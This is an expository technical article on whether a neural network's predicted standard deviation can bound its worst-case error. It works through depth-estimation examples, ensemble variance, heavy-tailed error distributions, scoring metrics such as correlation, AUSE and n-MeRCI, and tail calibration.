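# Does a model's predicted uncertainty bound its worst-case error?

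## Predicted uncertainty, tail error and worst-case error

A learned predictor is a function, usually a neural network, whose parameters have been fitted to example inputs and outputs. For each input, many such predictors output a prediction and a standard deviation that represents the typical size of the error. This standard deviation, or its square, the variance, is the *predicted uncertainty*. Engineers who build planners and controllers on top of a predictor often need a limit on the error rather than its typical size. Whether two or three times the predicted standard deviation can serve as that limit depends on how the network computes the standard deviation and on which errors the limit must cover.

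Suppose a network estimates depth from a single camera image. For each pixel, it predicts the distance in metres to the visible surface, along with a standard deviation in metres. If it predicts 20 m with a standard deviation of 1 m and the true distance is 23 m, the absolute error is 3 m. The *standardized error*, which is the absolute error divided by the predicted standard deviation for the same input, is 3. The error on this pixel therefore exceeds a limit of two standard deviations but is within a limit of four.

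Kim and Huang (2026), in *Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels*, measured this ratio for a depth network called MonoProb on KITTI, a widely used set of street scenes with laser-scanned distances. The median standardized error was about 1.3. It would have been 0.67 if the errors were Gaussian with the predicted standard deviation, so the errors were 1.94 times as large as the predicted uncertainty implied. At the nearest distances, where a car has the least room to spare, this factor was above three. Across all the uncertainty estimates they tried on KITTI, it ranged from 0.6 to 6, so at least one estimate overstated the error.

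### Where the standard deviation comes from

The simplest way to get a standard deviation out of a network is to give it a second output. Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2025), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models*, did this with Depth Anything V2, a large pretrained depth network: one output channel holds the depth and the other the variance. They trained both with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. For a prediction $\mu(x)$, a variance $\sigma^2(x)$ and a label $y$ it is, up to a constant,

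$$L = \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(x).$$

Nobody has to supply labels for the variance, as Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, emphasised. The first term falls as the variance grows and the second rises, so the loss has a minimum in between. Take a residual (label minus prediction) of 4 m. The loss is 8.0 at a standard deviation of 1 m, 1.9 at 4 m and 2.8 at 16 m, and the minimum lies exactly at 4 m. Over many examples with similar inputs, the best variance is the mean of the squared residuals:

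$$\sigma^2(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-\mu(x))^2 \mid x\big].$$

The predicted variance is an average over errors at similar inputs, and the loss has no term for the maximum error. A single 20 m error among thousands of small ones therefore hardly changes the variance. The network also learns the variance from residuals on the training data, so for an input unlike any in training, both the variance and the prediction are extrapolations.

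Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the loss used to train the variance gives smaller gradients to examples with larger predicted variance. These examples therefore have little effect on the prediction, and regions that the network fits badly tend to stay that way. MonoProb lacks even this imperfect training signal. It learns from images without distance labels, by reconstructing one view of a scene from another, and no term in its loss compares the standard deviation with an error in depth.

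Some predicted uncertainties are not standard deviations. VGGT, a network that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from images, outputs an uncertainty map, but *Uncertainty Quality of VGGT* (2026) notes that the map comes from a heuristic loss rather than a likelihood, so a multiple of it is not an error limit that holds with a known probability. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score and proves that, under a condition on the network's errors, it is approximately a *lower* bound on the error. A safety limit needs an upper bound, and a small score does not rule out a large error.

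A single network also gives no sign that another network, trained just as well, would have predicted something else. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, therefore trained several, by default five, on the same data with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. Such a set is an *ensemble*. Its prediction $\mu_*(x)$ is the average of the members' means. Treating the members as a mixture of $M$ Gaussians, with means $\mu_m$ and variances $\sigma_m^2$, gives the variance

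$$\sigma_*^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2(x) \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\mu_m(x)-\mu_*(x)\big)^2.$$

An ensemble's total variance is the mean of its members' variances plus the variance of their means. Suppose five members predict distances to a surface of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 m, each with a standard deviation of 1 m. The mean variance is 1 m² and the variance of the means is 2 m², so the total variance is 3 m² and the total standard deviation is about 1.7 m. If all five instead predict 20 m with the same standard deviation of 1 m, the total standard deviation falls to 1 m, whatever the true distance is.

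### Noise, ignorance and misspecification

The mean of the members' variances is the usual estimate of *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data and would remain even with more data of the same kind. The variance of the members' means is the usual estimate of *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the Swahili word "kichwa", whose meaning is either "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about the toss and the word, but a dictionary can remove only the uncertainty about the word.

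The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the set-up. A single image often cannot distinguish a small object nearby from a large one far away. For a network with one camera, this ambiguity behaves as noise. More single images would not remove it, but a second camera would. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore call the split a modelling convention rather than a property of the data.

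The formula does not explicitly include another source of error, *misspecification*, which occurs when no setting of the model's parameters can reproduce the truth. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish the best possible predictor, the best predictor that the model's parameters can express, and the predictor that training produced. More data can close the gap between the trained predictor and the best expressible one, but it cannot close the gap between the best expressible predictor and the best possible one, which is due to misspecification. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count misspecification as epistemic because a richer model would remove it. However, ensemble members that share an architecture can all converge on the same wrong answer, and their disagreement is then close to zero.

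The variance output does better here, more or less by accident. Write $f(x)$ for the true value and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2(x)$ for the variance of the noise around it. The mean squared residual that the loss aims for is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\mu(x))^2 \mid x\big] = \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2(x) + \big(f(x)-\mu(x)\big)^2,$$

so systematic error ends up in the books as noise. Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, saw both effects on a curve with no noise in it, $y = x + \sin 4x + \sin 13x$, sampled at 5,000 points. Networks with three hidden layers fitted the curve, and their disagreement was large only outside the training range, as it should be. Networks with one small hidden layer could not fit it. Their disagreement missed the errors, while a learned variance reflected them, though only inside the range of the training data.

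In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) make this mislabeling one of their main objections to current methods. They add that ensemble members share a single dataset, so their disagreement reflects the randomness of training but not how the predictions would change with a different sample of data. They advise reading epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty. *Can we trust our models?* (2026), a reply about classification, agrees that the spread of a suitably calibrated model cannot encode bias, but holds that such models can still be trusted locally. For limiting the error, the total variance matters more than how its parts are labeled, and the total can be about right even when the parts are mislabeled, at least where training data were plentiful.

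### Error against the label and error against the truth

KITTI's distances come from a laser scanner, which makes errors too. A test compares the prediction with a label $y$, which is the true value plus some noise. For a wall 20.0 m away, a prediction of 20.5 m and a label of 19.8 m give an error of 0.7 m against the label, but the error against the true distance is 0.5 m.

Whether a limit should cover the error against the true value or against the noisy outcome depends on where the noise arises. If it arises in the measuring instrument, the limit should cover the error against the true value. For example, whether a braking car hits a wall depends on the true distance to the wall, not on the noisy label. A predicted variance that includes label noise is then larger than it needs to be. If the noise is in the world, as when gusts of wind make a drone respond differently to the same command,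 the limit has to include the noisy outcome. The choice matters for worst-case error because Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the error against a noisy outcome is unbounded too, even when the error against the true value is bounded.

### Three meanings of "worst case"

People use "worst case" to mean at least three quantities, and a claim can be true of one but false of another.

The *test maximum* is the largest error in a test of $n$ points. Anyone with labels can observe it, and it can only grow as the test gets longer. It says something about other inputs if the test points are independent draws from the distribution that the predictor will meet in use. In that case, the probability that more than a fraction $p$ of all inputs have errors above the test maximum is at most $(1-p)^n$. With 1,000 points and $p$ = 0.3% this comes to 5%. So even a long test with no bad errors leaves room for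 three inputs in a thousand to be worse than anything in it, and in an image of 640 by 480 pixels that would be about 900 pixels. (Neighbouring pixels tend to share their errors, so a test on a few hundred images contains far fewer independent points than pixels.)

A *high quantile* is the value that some large share of errors, say 99.9%, stays below. The errors beyond it, the largest few percent or fewer, are *tail errors*. A test can only estimate a quantile, and it needs about 10,000 points to expect ten errors beyond the 99.9% quantile. The estimate holds in use only if there is no *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs met in use and those used for training or calibration. A planner that picks its own inputs can cause such a shift. Conformal prediction, which scales intervals using errors on held-out data, aims at the worst case in this sense, a high quantile of the error.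 It controls *coverage*, the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the interval. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish marginal coverage, an average over all inputs, from conditional coverage, which has to hold at (almost) every input. Intervals with 99% marginal coverage may miss the true value on every foggy image if 1% of the images are foggy.

The *worst-case error*, in the strict sense, is the *supremum* of the error over a stated region $R$ of inputs, $\sup_{x \in R} |f(x)-\mu(x)|$, which is the smallest number that no error in $R$ exceeds. This is the measure that matters for a controller that must never hit anything. A finite test alone cannot determine it, because the error may spike between test points. If we assume that the error changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs, and every point of $R$ lies within $\delta$ of a test point, then the supremum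 is at most the largest error in the test plus $L\delta$. The test does not establish $L$. With two or three input variables the bound may be usable, but an image has hundreds of thousands of input values, and no realistic test set comes close to filling that space.

### Average calibration

*Calibration* is agreement between reported uncertainty and observed errors. In its most common form, the mean squared error over a test set equals the mean predicted variance. The following five invented predictions meet this condition exactly.

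| Prediction | Predicted standard deviation (m) | Absolute error (m) | Standardized error | Predicted variance (m²) | Squared error (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 6.00 | 1 | 36 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 9 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 16 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 25 | 16 |
| **Mean** | | | | **11** | **11** |

Prediction A has the largest error and the smallest standard deviation. A limit of three standard deviations holds for B to E but fails for A, whose error is twice the limit. A limit of six standard deviations just covers A, but it is 30 m for E. Discarding every prediction with a standard deviation above 3 m does not remove A. Kim and Huang's headline figure is a ratio based on the median standardized error, which is less sensitive to extremes. By that measure, these predictions score 0.74, so the model would look too cautious.

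Checking calibration within smaller groups of predictions catches some of this. Kim and Huang also grouped pixels by predicted standard deviation and by distance. When MonoProb's standard deviation rose tenfold, the error rose only 5.5-fold, so it understated errors most for the pixels it reported as most certain. Multiplying all the standard deviations by one constant corrects the average but not this mismatch. Even with a constant fitted to the true distances, the uncertainty at the nearest distances remained too small. But these checks still average the errors within each group, so they can miss a large individual error. A group of 1,000 predictions with a standard deviation of 1 m can contain an error of 20 m and still be perfectly calibrated if the other 999 errors have a root mean square of about 0.78 m.

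Real networks do make large errors with small reported variances. Landgraf and colleagues counted a pixel as wrong if its predicted depth was off by a factor of 1.25 or more, and as uncertain if its variance was above the median for the image. With the Gaussian loss, 9% to 17% of the wrong pixels in indoor scenes had below-median uncertainty, depending on the size of the network, as did 29% to 38% in street scenes. The median is a lenient threshold because it counts about half the pixels in each image as uncertain, and these figures do not show whether the pixels with the largest errors were below it.

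*Semi-Dense Matching Uncertainty Is Not Just Local Confidence* (2026) examines a network that finds the same physical point in two photographs and refines each match within a small window. Because of that limit, an uncertainty computed from the refinement step alone cannot predict an error above roughly 10 pixels, so a match in entirely the wrong part of the photograph still gets a low uncertainty. A calibrated mixture that is not confined to the window gave these mismatches a high uncertainty.

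## What a correct variance implies about the largest errors, and how tests score it

Even if a network's variance output $\sigma^2(x)$ is exactly right for every input, with no error from extrapolation or model misspecification, it does not determine how far the largest errors lie beyond the reported standard deviation. That distance also depends on the shape of the error distribution, which the variance does not specify.

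### How many standard deviations a rare error takes

Chebyshev's inequality gives the most that follows from the variance alone. If a share $p$ of the errors $e$ are at least $k$ standard deviations in size, those errors contribute at least $p\,k^2\sigma^2$ to the mean squared error. The mean squared error is $\sigma^2$, so $p\,k^2$ cannot exceed 1:

$$P(|e| \ge k\sigma) \le \frac{1}{k^2}.$$

Holding the probability to one in a million requires $k = 1{,}000$. No smaller multiple is enough without a further assumption, because one distribution reaches the bound. Its error is zero in all but one case in a million and exactly 1,000 standard deviations in that case, so its variance is $\sigma^2$, as reported.

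Gaussian errors are far tamer, and need a multiple of only 4.9. The Student t distribution lies in between. It looks like a bell curve near the centre, but its tails fall off as a power of the error, and a parameter called the degrees of freedom sets the power. With 3 degrees of freedom the variance is 3, so dividing by $\sqrt{3}$ brings it to 1. The probability of a standardized error $z$ beyond $k$ is then

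$$P(|z| > k) = 1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\arctan k + \frac{k}{1+k^2}\right) \approx \frac{4}{3\pi k^3} \quad \text{for large } k.$$

Setting this to one in a million gives $k \approx 75$.

| Share of errors beyond the limit | Gaussian | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom, unit variance | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.96 | 1.84 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 3.4 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 3.3 | 7.5 | 32 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.9 | 16 | 100 |
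| 1 in a million | 4.9 | 75 | 1,000 |

If a depth network reports a standard deviation of 1 m for a surface 20 m away, the limits in the last row are 4.9 m, 75 m and a kilometre. A camera that takes 30 images a second at 640 by 480 pixels produces about nine million pixels a second, so a one-in-a-million error occurs about nine times a second on average.

At the 5% level, in the top row, the Student t needs a slightly *smaller* multiple than the Gaussian, so ordinary checks miss the difference. An engineer who checks that two standard deviations cover about 95% of the errors would find 95.9% coverage with Student t errors and 95.4% with Gaussian ones, and might conclude that the heavy-tailed model was more cautious.

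Extra assumptions lower Chebyshev's bound of $1{,}000\sigma$, though not always by much. If the error density has a single peak at zero, Gauss's inequality lowers the bound to $667\sigma$. If the mean fourth power of the error is known to equal the Gaussian value of $3\sigma^4$, applying Chebyshev's argument to fourth powers gives $42\sigma$. The Student t with 3 degrees of freedom has an infinite mean fourth power, so the fourth-power bound doesn't apply to it.

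Errors can easily have heavy tails even when the predicted variance is correct. Suppose one image in a hundred contains haze that the network cannot detect. Errors are Gaussian in both conditions, with a standard deviation of 5 m in haze and 0.87 m otherwise. Given what the network can see, the correct variance is $0.99 \times 0.87^2 + 0.01 \times 5^2 \approx 1$ m². About one error in a million exceeds 19 m, or 19 reported standard deviations, although neither condition has heavy tails by itself.

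Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, uses a continuous version of this mixture. If the variance of Gaussian errors follows an inverse-gamma distribution, a standard model for variances, the combined errors follow a Student t distribution exactly. Pernot also fitted a Student t to the standardized errors from nine published test sets of model predictions for molecules and materials. The fitted degrees of freedom ranged from 0.85 to 20, and four of the nine were below 4. These fits suggest that 3 degrees of freedom is not a contrived choice, but they match the whole distribution rather than its far end, so they are weak evidence about a one-in-a-million error.

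More training data thins the tail of the error distribution only slowly in one setting where theory gives an answer. Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Risk Minimization on Entry-Wise I.I.D. Heavy-Tailed Data*, study linear regression in which the input features have power-law tails with an exponent $\alpha$ below 2, so their variance is infinite. As the number of examples per dimension, $\kappa$, grows, typical errors shrink as $\kappa^{-1/\alpha}$, which is faster than the $\kappa^{-1/2}$ for Gaussian features. But the probability of exceeding a fixed large error falls only as $1/\kappa$, whereas it falls exponentially with Gaussian features. At $\alpha = 1$, ten times the data makes the typical error ten times smaller and a 20 m error only ten times rarer. The prediction errors in this setting also have infinite variance, so no finite predicted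 variance could be correct.

### The largest error grows with the test

The largest standardized error in a test tends to grow with the number of test points, at a rate that depends on the tail. For $n$ independent Gaussian errors, the expected maximum is at most $\sqrt{2\ln(2n)}$, which grows very slowly. For the Student t above, the level that one test point in $n$ exceeds grows as $n^{1/3}$, and the expected maximum is about 1.35 times that level. If we assume only that the variance is correct, the expected maximum is at most $\sqrt{n}$, because the square of the maximum cannot exceed the sum of the squares, which averages $n$.

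| Independent test points | Gaussian | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom, unit variance | Limit from the variance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million | 5.0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 6.2 | 1,000 | 32,000 |

If the errors are Gaussian, a team that tests 1,000 points and then makes a million predictions in deployment should raise its multiple from about 3.4 to 5. If they follow the Student t, the multiple has to rise tenfold, and tenfold again if the number of predictions grows by another factor of a thousand.

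Extreme value theory describes such tails with a single number, the shape parameter $\xi$. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, give the standard result: under broad conditions, the amount by which a variable exceeds a high threshold, suitably rescaled, follows a generalized Pareto distribution,

$$P(\text{rescaled excess} > x) = (1+\xi x)^{-1/\xi}.$$

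A positive $\xi$ means power-law decay, zero means exponential decay, and a negative $\xi$ means that the variable has a finite maximum. Gaussian errors have $\xi = 0$, and the Student t with 3 degrees of freedom has $\xi = 1/3$. If an error exceeds 4 standard deviations, the chance that it also exceeds 8 is about one in eight for this Student t and about two in a hundred billion for a Gaussian.

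### Why a perfect model can show a weak correlation

Many tests measure the Pearson correlation between the size of the errors and the predicted standard deviation, rather than looking for a limit on the errors. This correlation is often low, partly for reasons unrelated to the model's quality.

Let the predicted standard deviation $\sigma$ vary from input to input with mean $m$ and standard deviation $cm$, so that $c$ is its relative spread. Suppose the model is perfect and Gaussian: the absolute error on each input is $\sigma|z|$, where $z$ is standard normal and independent of $\sigma$. The mean of $|z|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$. The covariance between $\sigma$ and the absolute error is then

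$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]\,\mathbb{E}|z| - \mathbb{E}[\sigma]^2\,\mathbb{E}|z| = \sqrt{2/\pi}\;c^2m^2,$$

and the variance of the absolute error is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z^2] - \big(\mathbb{E}[\sigma]\,\mathbb{E}|z|\big)^2 = m^2\,(1+c^2-2/\pi).$$

Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation

$$\rho = \frac{\sqrt{2/\pi}\;c}{\sqrt{1+c^2-2/\pi}}.$$

Suppose errors are Gaussian and a model predicts their standard deviation perfectly. The correlation between the predicted standard deviation and the absolute error then depends only on $c$, the standard deviation of the predictions divided by their mean. The correlation is 0.13 at $c = 0.1$, about 0.51 at $c = 0.5$, and about 0.68 at $c = 1$. It never exceeds 0.80, however widely the predictions vary. If the true noise is the same everywhere, a perfect model predicts a constant, so there is no correlation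 to measure.

Weather forecasters worked this out decades ago, because they use the spread of an ensemble of forecasts to predict the average forecast's error. Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, trace the limit of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ to a 1993 paper by Houtekamer. They explain that each forecast's error is a single draw from its own distribution, so a wide distribution often produces a small error and a narrow one occasionally produces a large one. In their model the logarithm of the spread is Gaussian, with a standard deviation they put at 0.3 to 0.5 in real ensembles. By the formula above, this puts the ceiling between 0.36 and 0.53. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, add that spread should be most informative when it is unusually large or unusually small.

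The raw correlation is therefore hard to compare between systems. Hopson, Weiss and Webster, in *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*, examined rainfall forecasts for the Brahmaputra catchment at four lead times and found correlations between 0.33 and 0.41. To find what a perfect model would score, they treated one randomly chosen ensemble member as if it were the observed rainfall, and got 0.49 to 0.68. Two lead times had nearly equal raw correlations, 0.33 and 0.36, but the first was about half of the achievable 0.68 and the second about three quarters of the achievable 0.49. *Assessing the ensemble spread error relationship* objects more generally that the correlation mixes up the reliability of the spread with the stability of the physical system. It recommends asking separately whether the spread varies enough to be worth computing.

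Machine learning papers rarely report a ceiling, but Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) did in *DEUP*. For a model of how pairs of drugs interact, they drew artificial errors from the model's own predicted standard deviations, computed the correlation those errors would give, and reported the real correlation as a share of it. This removes the effect of $c$ but doesn't check the scale of the standard deviations, because dividing them all by ten changes neither correlation.

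The ceiling also depends on the Gaussian assumption. The same derivation holds for any standardized error $z$ that has unit variance and is independent of $\sigma$, with the mean of $|z|$ in place of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$. For the Student t with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to unit variance, that mean is $2/\pi \approx 0.64$, and the ceiling at $c = 0.5$ drops from 0.51 to 0.35. If every error equalled plus or minus one predicted standard deviation, the correlation would be 1. Some authors correlate the squared error with the variance instead. A perfect Gaussian model then scores $d/\sqrt{2+3d^2}$, where $d$ is the relative spread of the variance, and cannot exceed $\sqrt{1/3} \approx 0.58$.

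### Maxima within groups of equal variance

A tester who cares about large errors might sort the test points by predicted standard deviation, form groups in which it is nearly equal, and compare it with the *largest* error in each group. The correlation usually jumps. To see why, write the largest error in a group as $\sigma M$, where $M$ is the maximum of the group's standardized errors, and let $r$ be the standard deviation of $M$ divided by its mean. For groups of the same size, the earlier derivation gives

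$$\rho = \frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2 + (1+c^2)\,r^2}}.$$

The correlation depends on $r$, the relative scatter of the maximum. For a single Gaussian error, $r$ is 0.76, which gives the correlation of 0.51 found above for $c = 0.5$. For the maximum of 100 Gaussian errors, $r$ is about 0.15, and for the maximum of 1,000 it is about 0.10. The maximum of many light-tailed errors is almost a fixed multiple of $\sigma$, so at the same $c$ the correlation rises to 0.95 with groups of 100 and 0.98 with groups of 1,000.

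This fails when the errors have heavy tails. For the Student t with 3 degrees of freedom, $r$ levels off at about 0.68 as the groups grow, because one exceptional error can always dominate its group. The correlation levels off at 0.55. Averaging the errors in each group would hide the problem. With groups of 100, the correlation between $\sigma$ and the mean absolute error is about 0.97 even for the Student t. Hopson and colleagues likewise found that the correlation for their "perfect" forecasts came close to 1 once they averaged errors within bins of similar spread.

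So a correlation near 1 with the group maxima is some evidence of light tails, as well as of correct ordering, but it does not bound the errors. Dividing every predicted standard deviation by ten leaves the correlation at 0.98 but makes the multiple needed to cover the errors ten times larger. The correlation also does not distinguish a test whose maxima are at 3.4 standard deviations from one whose maxima are at 5. The groups also have to contain the same number of points. If the tester divides the range of $\sigma$ into intervals of equal width, the intervals with more points have larger maxima for that reason alone.

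### What each score hides

Pearson correlation does not depend on the scale of the predicted uncertainty, as the last example showed. Pickering and Sapsis (2022) argue in favour of correlation in *Structure and Distribution Metric for Quantifying the Quality of Uncertainty*, but one of their experiments shows this limitation. They fitted a Gaussian process (a statistical model that computes its own standard deviation) and an ensemble of ten neural networks to nine points from a simulated nonlinear wave equation. The networks' predicted variance was better at locating the large errors, with a correlation with squared error of 0.69, against 0.45 for the Gaussian process. But the networks were far worse at limiting those errors, since their nominal 95% interval contained only 14% of the test points, against 88% for the Gaussian process.

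Their 0.69 is also above the Gaussian ceiling of 0.58. This can happen because the target function had no noise, so the errors were fixed features of the fit rather than random draws around it. Pickering and Sapsis are equally right to object to coverage, because in higher dimensions the Gaussian process reported a large, nearly constant variance that covered almost everything but had almost no correlation with the error.

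Spearman correlation replaces the values with their ranks, so a few enormous errors cannot dominate it, but it also does not register how enormous they are. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression* (Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) advises against it altogether, after finding values near zero even for the true distribution of its synthetic data. In one of those datasets, the noise has a standard deviation proportional to $|\cos(1.5\pi x)|$, which gives $c \approx 0.48$. The Pearson correlation for the true distribution should therefore be about 0.50. A direct calculation puts the Spearman correlation at about 0.5 as well, but the paper reports 0.03. A mistake in computing the score seems a more likely explanation than a flaw in rank correlation, so the paper's advice needs better support.

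They prefer the *sparsification curve*. The tester removes the most uncertain predictions step by step and plots the mean absolute error (MAE) of those that remain. If the ordering is good, the curve falls steadily. For comparison the tester draws an ideal curve, the *oracle*, by removing the largest errors first. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues write the area between the two as

$$\text{AUSE} = \int_0^1 \frac{\text{MAE}(S^{U}_{\alpha}) - \text{MAE}(S^{*}_{\alpha})}{\text{MAE}(S)}\, d\alpha,$$

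where $S$ is the test set, $S^{U}_{\alpha}$ is what remains after removing the share $\alpha$ with the largest uncertainty, and $S^{*}_{\alpha}$ is what remains after removing the share $\alpha$ with the largest errors. A value of zero would require the uncertainty to rank every error correctly. The true distribution scored 0.23 on the dataset just described and 0.59 on one with constant noise, so here too a perfect model looks imperfect.

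A sparsification curve uses only the order of the uncertainties, and it averages the errors. Suppose the most *certain* of 10,000 predictions is wrong by 20 times the mean error. That point stays in the set until the end, which is the worst possible ranking for it, but the AUSE rises by only about 0.02. The error is easier to see in the plot than in the area, because the curve turns sharply upward at the right-hand edge, where few points remain.

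Moukari, Simon and colleagues (2019), in *n-MeRCI*, also object that sparsification tests nothing but ranking. Their score puts a scale back in. They compute the standardized error of every test point, take the 95th percentile $\lambda$, and multiply all the predicted standard deviations by it, so that the rescaled values cover 95% of the errors. The score compares the average width that results with the mean absolute error:

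$$\text{n-MeRCI} = \frac{\lambda\,\bar{\sigma} - \text{MAE}}{q_{95} - \text{MAE}}.$$

Here $\bar{\sigma}$ is the mean predicted standard deviation and $q_{95}$ is the 95th percentile of the absolute errors. An uncertainty equal to the actual error scores 0, and a constant uncertainty scores 1. Moukari and colleagues leave out the worst 5% because the measured depths in their dataset contain mistakes and they did not want a few bad labels to decide the result. The worst 5% remain in the mean absolute error but do not affect $\lambda$, so two networks whose worst standardized errors are 5 and 500 can have the same $\lambda$. Excluding these errors may be acceptable for ranking methods against flawed labels, but it discards most of the evidence about tail errors.

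*Recall* of the largest errors measures the tail directly. It is the share of the 1% of points with the largest errors that are also among the 1% with the largest predicted standard deviations. A perfect model also scores well below 100% on this test. If the errors are Gaussian and the predicted standard deviations follow a log-normal distribution with $c = 0.5$, recall is only about 25%. Counting the most uncertain 10% of points instead raises it to a little over 80%, so chance alone puts nearly a fifth of the largest errors outside that group. A planner that avoids the most uncertain inputs would still encounter these errors. Recall also gives the same weight to an error that barely makes the top 1% as to one ten times larger, and multiplying every predicted standard deviation by the same factor does not change it.

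Of these scores, the largest standardized error comes closest to measuring a bound, since it is the smallest multiple of the predicted standard deviation that would have covered every error in the test. Its value means little without the number of independent test points. A perfect Gaussian model typically produces a maximum of about 5 in a million points, but in a test of 1,000 points it would reach 5 only about once in 1,700 tests. A maximum of 5 in the smaller test is therefore strong evidence of heavy tails or of a standard deviation that is too small. The largest ratio may also come from a harmless point, such as an error of 1 cm with a reported standard deviation of 0.1 mm. And a model can make the score arbitrarily low by reporting enormous uncertainties everywhere, so the score should be reported with a measure of how wide those uncertainties are.

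### Heavy tails make calibration statistics unreliable

Pernot shows that heavy tails also undermine calibration statistics, which seem safer than the statistics above because they have a known target value. Testers compare the mean squared error with the mean predicted variance, and they also compare the mean squared standardized error with 1. Both tests follow from the assumption that each error is a draw from a distribution with the reported standard deviation, so they should agree.

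The two tests disagreed on five of Pernot's nine test sets, which had between 2,040 and 13,885 points and uncertainties that their authors had already calibrated. In three cases the comparison of means accepted the model and the standardized version rejected it, and in the other two the results were reversed. Pernot later compared the tests on 33 further datasets of materials properties and found that they agreed on only 14.

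Much of the disagreement came from a few very large predicted uncertainties. These strongly affect the mean variance but hardly affect the standardized errors, because they appear in the denominator. Removing the 5% largest uncertainties notably improved the agreement on three of the five sets. On the other two, the errors had very heavy tails, and Pernot concludes that one cannot tell from either statistic whether those models are calibrated.

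For example, the largest 0.1% of errors from the unit-variance Student t account for 17% of its variance, compared with 1.3% for a Gaussian. In a test of 5,000 points, a single error of 75 standard deviations adds $75^2/5000 \approx 1.1$ to the mean squared standardized error, more than the target value of 1. Most tests contain no such error and give a value below 1, but an occasional test gives one far above it.

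Adding confidence intervals does not make the test reliable. The usual method, the *bootstrap*, resamples the observed errors many times to see how much a statistic varies, so it cannot include a large error that has not yet occurred. Pernot generated 1,000 synthetic datasets of 5,000 points each, calibrated by construction, and counted how often a 95% bootstrap interval contained the correct value. With Student t errors, the intervals became unreliable below about 6 degrees of freedom, and at 2.1 degrees of freedom only 65% of them contained the correct value. With Gaussian errors and heavy-tailed uncertainties, intervals for the standardized test still contained the correct value 95% of the time, while those for the comparison of means did so less than 80% of the time. Pernot therefore recommends the standardized test, together with a check on the skewness of the squared errors to flag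 datasets where even that test is doubtful.

The tests can also wrongly pass a dataset. One of the 33 passed the standardized test despite a huge mean squared standardized error, because outliers had made the interval so wide that it still contained 1. The same problem affects a common correction, which multiplies all the predicted standard deviations by a constant chosen to bring the mean squared standardized error to 1. With heavy tails, that constant depends largely on whether the calibration data happened to include a rare large error.

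### Tail calibration

A *proper scoring rule* scores the whole predicted distribution, and the true distribution has the best expected score. The Gaussian likelihood used to train variance outputs is one example. Allen and colleagues, extending earlier work by Brehmer and Strokorb, show that neither a single proper scoring rule nor a whole class of them can distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail. Shifting a millionth of the probability further out barely changes an expected score, however much it matters for safety.

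They propose checking the tail on its own. Let $Y$ be the outcome, $F$ the predicted cumulative distribution and $t$ a high threshold. The forecast is *tail calibrated* if two conditions hold as $t$ approaches the largest value that $Y$ can take (infinity, if there is none). The *occurrence* condition is that outcomes exceed the threshold as often as predicted:

$$\frac{P(Y>t)}{\mathbb{E}[1-F(t)]} \to 1.$$

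The *severity* condition concerns how far they exceed it. For each outcome above $t$, compute its position within the part of the predicted distribution above $t$,

$$U_t = \frac{F(Y)-F(t)}{1-F(t)}.$$

These positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many lie near 1, the predicted tail is too light.

Neither condition suffices alone. A forecast can have the right shape beyond the threshold and still underestimate the number of exceedances by a factor of a hundred, so severity holds but occurrence fails. Allen and colleagues construct a "misinformed" forecaster for which occurrence holds but severity fails. Each outcome comes from an exponential distribution with a randomly drawn scale, and the forecaster uses a scale drawn independently from the same source. On average, the forecasts give the right frequency above every threshold. But an outcome is usually large because its true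 scale was large, and the forecaster, using the wrong scale, badly underestimates how far beyond the threshold it will go.

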